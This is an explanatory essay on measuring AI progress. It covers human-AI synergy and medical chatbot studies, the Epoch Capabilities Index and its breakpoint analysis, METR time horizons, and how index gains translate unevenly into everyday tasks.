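People sometimes improve on a strong model's answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) analysed 667 people's answers to multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. Working alone, people got 55.5% right, GPT-4o got 71%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, got 39%. People working with GPT-4o did better than either did alone. One possible reason this differs from Merali's result is that these questions have right answers, which people can sometimes check by working through the problem.

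The better model's lead still shrank, from 32 percentage points between the models to about 8 between their users. GPT-4o raised people's scores by about 24 points and Llama by about 16, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Both models date from 2024 and differ mainly in size, so this doesn't measure progress over time, but it is another case in which a large difference on a test shrank in use.

### Medical advice with and without a user

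The loss can be much larger when people have to describe the problem themselves. Researchers led by Andrew Bean at the Oxford Internet Institute asked members of the public to work out what was wrong in medical scenarios and what to do about it. Doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. According to The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods*, the 1,298 participants were in Britain and used either a chatbot or their usual resources, such as an internet search or the National Health Service website.

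The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* reports that the people who did not use them mostly used search engines.

| | Right condition | Right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People with a model | under 34.5% | about 44% |
| People using search engines | over 40% | not given |

The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that people who used chatbots were significantly worse at naming the medical condition than those who used search, and no better at choosing what to do.

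The university gives three reasons. People often didn't know which facts the model needed, small changes in wording led to very different answers, and the answers mixed good and bad advice that people struggled to tell apart. Science News describes two participants who told GPT-4o about symptoms of the same dangerous brain bleed (a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light). One wrote that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o advised getting help immediately. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room.

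A model with more medical knowledge would not have helped these people much. They named the right condition about 36% as often as the models did alone. If that proportion stayed the same, raising the models' own score from 94.9% to 100% would raise the users' score by less than 2 percentage points. A new model could halve or even eliminate its errors on a benchmark built from complete case descriptions while its users' scores barely changed.

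Newer models could still help by changing the proportion, for example by asking whether the headache came on suddenly. The models in the Oxford study were current in late 2024, so its results are weak evidence of how people would do with the models of late 2026. Adam Mahdi, the senior researcher, told Science News that he planned to study how these conversations change over time.

Some newer tests cover part of the problem. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested how well five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, judged how urgently a patient needed care. They were right 63.6% of the time when the prompt resembled an exam question and demanded one of four letters, and 70.1% when it was more like a patient's message. Everyday wording is therefore not necessarily a problem for newer models. But no patients took part, so the test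 didn't show what happens when someone leaves out the crucial fact. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) argues that medical tests of language models generally start too late, after someone has turned a vague worry into a clear description.

### Changing the conversation instead of the model

In *SymptomAI*, a much larger study, Breda, Yousif and colleagues at Google (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 users of the Fitbit app to one of five chatbots built on Gemini. One let the user lead the conversation. The other four asked follow-up questions before giving a final list of possible diagnoses, and their lists were on average about 28% more accurate. The researchers judged accuracy against diagnoses that some users reported getting from a health professional.

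The user-led chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash without special instructions. The improvement came from telling the chatbot to interview the user, not from a more capable model. If developers train newer models to interview users by default, the models will become more useful to patients even without more medical knowledge.

Breda and colleagues' result doesn't show that interviews would have closed the gap in the Oxford study, because they graded the chatbot's list, while the Oxford researchers graded what people concluded after reading the chatbot's advice. According to Science News, participants sometimes ignored a chatbot's diagnosis even when it was correct.

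The user's skill also matters. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with a language model or with traditional materials. The model helped on average, but people who were bad at drawing out, filtering and checking its answers gained little or even did worse. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. Giving people a map of the subject's main concepts made the results more even.

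Asking users whether a chatbot helped is a poor substitute for measuring the outcome. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot that guides people through preparing for a doctor's appointment with a plain one built on the same model. Users rated the guided chatbot higher, and so did clinicians who reviewed the conversations without knowing which chatbot was which. But the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated, so the conversations users rated highest were not reliably the ones clinicians rated highest.

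## One scale from many benchmarks, and whether progress has sped up

The comparisons so far can show that models have improved, but not whether they are improving faster than before. Researchers would need to place a long series of models on one scale, including several from before and after any speed-up. Epoch AI built such a scale by combining many benchmarks, and found that the best score grew almost twice as fast in the two years to late 2025 as in the two years before. Most of the evidence comes from programming and mathematics, so it may not apply to everyday tasks.

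### Why one benchmark can't cover several years

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, in March 2023, which left later models little room to improve. On a mock version of the AIME, a much harder American math competition, GPT-4 scored 1% and GPT-5 scored 91% in August 2025. On FrontierMath, which is harder still, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1% in June 2024 and GPT-5 scored 27%. GSM8K scores alone would show almost no progress after GPT-4, and FrontierMath scores alone would show almost none before late 2024.

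The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Most models have scores on only a few of them. An earlier version of the index used 1,123 scores from 147 models on 39 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Google DeepMind funded the paper behind the index, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of the company's safety researchers helped write it.

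### Ability, difficulty and slope

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model an ability, *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty, *D*, and a slope, *α*. The expected score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

The log-odds of the score therefore equal *α*(*C* − *D*). A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as ability increases. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, and WeirdML, a set of unusual programming tasks, both have a difficulty of 145.4. ARC-AGI's slope is 0.21, so a model needs to gain about 13 points of ability to go from 20% to 80%. WeirdML's slope is only 0.08, so the same rise takes about 35 points.

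An invented example shows how the formula can compare two models that never took the same test.

| | Easy test (slope 0.1) | Hard test (slope 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50% | not tested |
| Middle model | 88% | 12% |
| New model | not tested | 50% |

A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, and 88% has log-odds of about 2, so on the easy test the middle model is 2/0.1 = 20 points of ability ahead of the old one. On the hard test, the new model is 2/0.2 = 10 points ahead of the middle one. The new model is therefore 30 points ahead of the old one, and the formula predicts that it would score about 95% on the easy test.

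The example takes the slopes as known, but in the real index a computer estimates every ability, difficulty and slope together from all the scores. Arena's ratings link old and new models through chains of votes in much the same way.

Scores close to 0% or 100% are unreliable for linking results across tests. If the middle model had scored 1% on the hard test instead of 2%, the new model's lead would be 3.5 points larger, even though one lucky answer in a hundred could account for the difference between those two scores. The index therefore includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%.

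The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI sets the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and all other values are relative to those two. New results can shift a model's value by a point or so, even if nobody has retested it.

### Finding the break

To look for a change of pace, Epoch AI took 149 models released from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that set a record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a break. For each date, it fitted two straight lines, joined at that date, to the records. The best date was the one that gave the smallest sum of squared distances between the lines and the records.

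Suppose the best score in five successive years is 100, 108, 116, 131 and 146. It rises by 8 points a year until year 3, then by 15 points a year.

| Position of the break | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| No break | 34.3 |
| Year 2 | 14.7 |
| Year 3 | 0 |
| Year 4 | 14.7 |

The search finds the right year for the break. But a break in the wrong year also more than halves the error compared with a straight line, because a bent line is more flexible. A better fit is therefore weak evidence of a break unless the improvement is large enough to justify the extra flexibility.

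In the real data, the best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The best score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast. The bent line did better than a straight one on two standard measures that penalize extra flexibility. When Epoch AI repeated the comparison on 2,000 random resamples of the records, the bent line did better about 90% of the time on one measure and 80% on the other.

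The 8 April date is very uncertain. Its 90% interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, and the interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times. One reason is that GPT-4 held the record for almost a year after its release in March 2023, and Claude 3 Opus then beat it by less than a point. That pause fits Mollick's impression in 2024 that models had seemed stuck at GPT-4's level.

Requiring the two lines to meet may also have moved the date. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024, after the interval ends. In a later analysis, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning models and other models, without making them meet. In September 2024 the reasoning line was nearly 5 points above the other. If extended backwards, they would cross in about February 2024. So a sudden jump in September, followed by faster growth, could look like a break in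 the spring when the lines have to meet.

Progress may also have sped up gradually rather than at a single point. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier data and checked how well each predicted the following six months. Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models predicted the index best, but several smoothly accelerating curves also did well. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence about when or how it did.

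### The newest values

Epoch AI repeated the analysis with data from 1 September 2026. The record score has risen almost linearly since the first reasoning models, by 14 points a year. It rose by 6 points a year before them, as did the record among models without reasoning until early 2025. Two weeks later, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* listed GPT-6 Astra as the new leader.

| Record-holder | Released | Index |
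|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 137 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 |

The record rose by 29 points from o1-mini to GPT-6 Astra, in almost exactly two years. How much that gain raises the score on a particular test depends on the test's slope. On ARC-AGI, the formula predicts a score of about 14% for a model with o1-mini's ability and about 99% for one with Astra's. On WeirdML, it predicts 33% and 84%.

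Astra's score of 166 is within a point of the trend line. The index therefore shows one change of pace, in 2024, and no clear sign of another by September 2026.

The results may differ when unreleased models are included. According to Globaia, METR, an organization that tests AI agents, estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's own version of the index, which included models the company had not released. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

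### METR's time horizon

METR measures models' abilities in human working time instead of on an abstract scale. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, measured in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

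METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and times them. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The model's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. That 50% can combine tasks the model always completes with tasks it always fails. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

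In METR's original data, from 2019 to 2025, the horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months. Epoch AI searched METR's results for a break in the trend and found a 40% speed-up in October 2024. METR has since added more long tasks, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* now reports a doubling time since 2023 of about 129 days (95% interval 104 to 158). At that pace, the horizon grows about 50-fold in two years, compared with 11-fold at the original pace. But METR (2026) warns that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set.

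The two measures agree fairly well. According to Epoch AI, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the index came out. At 14 points a year, that would mean a doubling every 130 days. This agreement supports the estimates of progress in programming but adds little evidence about other work, since both measures rely heavily on programming tasks.

The time horizon is also close to saturation and has become hard to measure. In METR's original task set, o1 had a horizon of 39 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5, released 11 months later, reached 4 hours 49 minutes. The interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 2 hours to more than 20. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in the newer set, and Globaia puts the longest horizon, from April 2026, at roughly 17 hours. METR considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable because the set has too few tasks that long.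 In January 2026, it had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes on these long tasks as illegitimate.

### Does the speed-up apply to everyday tasks?

METR's tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole. In other fields, the horizon grew at a similar rate but its length was very different. The idea of a horizon may be a poor fit for ordinary office writing, since MIT's raters found that success hardly fell as tasks got longer.

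The index covers a wider range of tasks, including ARC-AGI's abstract puzzles, mathematics and programming. Epoch AI aims for benchmarks that are varied, widely used and economically valuable. But it warned in April 2026 that its evidence of a speed-up was concentrated in programming and mathematics. Answers in these fields are easy to check automatically, which suits them to reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and learns from scores for its results. A letter to a landlord can't be checked this way, so this training may have improved letters less.

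The same report found no speed-up on WeirdML, even though it tests programming. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers had not focused on these conditions in recent training. The data covered only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so the analysis could have missed a real speed-up. But the result suggests that progress can speed up in one kind of programming without speeding up in another.

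### Uneven gains across abilities

A single score can hide large differences between a model's abilities. In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) at Google and the University of Washington first gave models parts of a standard human IQ test. GPT-4o scored higher than 99.7% of people on verbal comprehension but higher than only 0.3% on reasoning about pictures. The researchers then wrote nine harder tests and gave them to six Gemini models. The table shows the results for the three Pro models on six of those tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro came out 17 to 21 months after Gemini 1.5 Pro, depending on which version of 1.5 Pro the researchers used.

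| Test | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining mostly rare words | 96.7% | 97.8% | 99.5% |
| Reversing strings of digits | 55.6% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Algebra puzzles in words | 61.5% | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Algebra puzzles in pictures | 28.2% | 69.2% | 97.4% |
| Completing visual patterns | 35.6% | 62.2% | 80.0% |
| Finding what is missing from a picture | 55.1% | 63.3% | 79.6% |

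Galatzer-Levy and colleagues conclude that models learned the algebra much faster in words than in pictures and that their ability to make sense of a scene "remained largely stagnant". The first is true of the middle generation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did equally well in both formats. The second is too strong, because Gemini 1.5 Pro found the missing part in 27 of 49 pictures and Gemini 3.1 Pro found it in 39, an improvement that is probably not due to chance.

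The gains are still uneven. Gemini 3.1 Pro made almost no mistakes on the first four tests but got about a fifth of the questions wrong on the last two. OpenAI's models, from o1 to GPT-5.4, showed a similar pattern on the visual tests. This matters to someone who photographs a half-built bookcase and asks which part is missing. Most of the remaining mistakes on Google's later exam of easy questions also involved pictures.

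Even the best models have different strengths. GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index, but Fable leads by 167 to 164 on a version that counts only software engineering. Epoch AI publishes separate versions for mathematics, software and cybersecurity, and none for household or ordinary office tasks.

### A general index as a guide to ordinary use

The main argument for the index is that models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do on the parts of an IQ test. A developer can train a model for one benchmark, but doing so for 41 is harder. Epoch AI also runs some tests itself and uses independent results, so developers can't raise a model's index just by publishing its best scores.

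The index also ranks models in roughly the same order as several everyday tests do. It matches the order of all five models on OpenAI's chart of household tasks, assuming the chart's GPT-5.6 is Sol, the strongest version. It also matches the order of the four OpenAI models that answered business cases. But the size of a model's gain on the index is a poor predictor of how much better it will be at these tasks.

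| Everyday test | Models compared, with index values | Gain on the index | Gain on the test, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office chores (WorkBench) | GPT-4o (129) to GPT-5 (150) | 21 | 15.3 |
| Office chores (WorkBench) | GPT-4o (129) to Mistral Medium 3.5 (143) | 14 | −7.6 |
| Business cases | GPT-4.1 (138) to GPT-5 (150) | 12 | 4.2 |
| Business cases | Claude Sonnet 4.6 (152) to Claude Fable 5 (162) | 10 | −0.4 |
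| Household tasks (LifeVal) | GPT-5.2 (153) to GPT-5.4 (156) | 3 | 23.8 |
| Household tasks (LifeVal) | GPT-5.4 (156) to GPT-6 Astra (166) | 10 | 7.6 |

Some of these differences have little to do with ability. Business-case scores may be near their ceiling, and GPT-5.2 lost points on household tasks because it ran out of tokens. Reasoning settings may also differ between the index and the other tests. But 10-point gains on the index often bring users different amounts of improvement.

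Many people also use weaker versions of the models at the top of the index. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 162 in April 2026, but GPT-5.5 Instant, a faster version released the next month, scored 144. That is about a point above o1, which was 16 months older. Someone who moved from o1 to GPT-5.5 Instant may have gained speed and newer features, but they gained hardly any ability by this measure.

Developers can still raise the index without making models more useful, by training for several of its benchmarks at once. Epoch AI sees some evidence that this is more common among models with freely downloadable weights. The index also leaves out ratings based on people's votes, so it doesn't measure whether people like a model's answers.

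Epoch AI has since tried six models on work from its own office. *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 none of them met the organization's standard for employees, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on the index. The standard is demanding, and the result doesn't show how much closer the models had come to meeting it since 2024.

To find out whether progress on everyday tasks has sped up, researchers would need scores from a long series of models on the same test of those tasks. WorkBench comes closest, but its 2026 rerun included only three models from before 2025, which is too few to establish the earlier pace.
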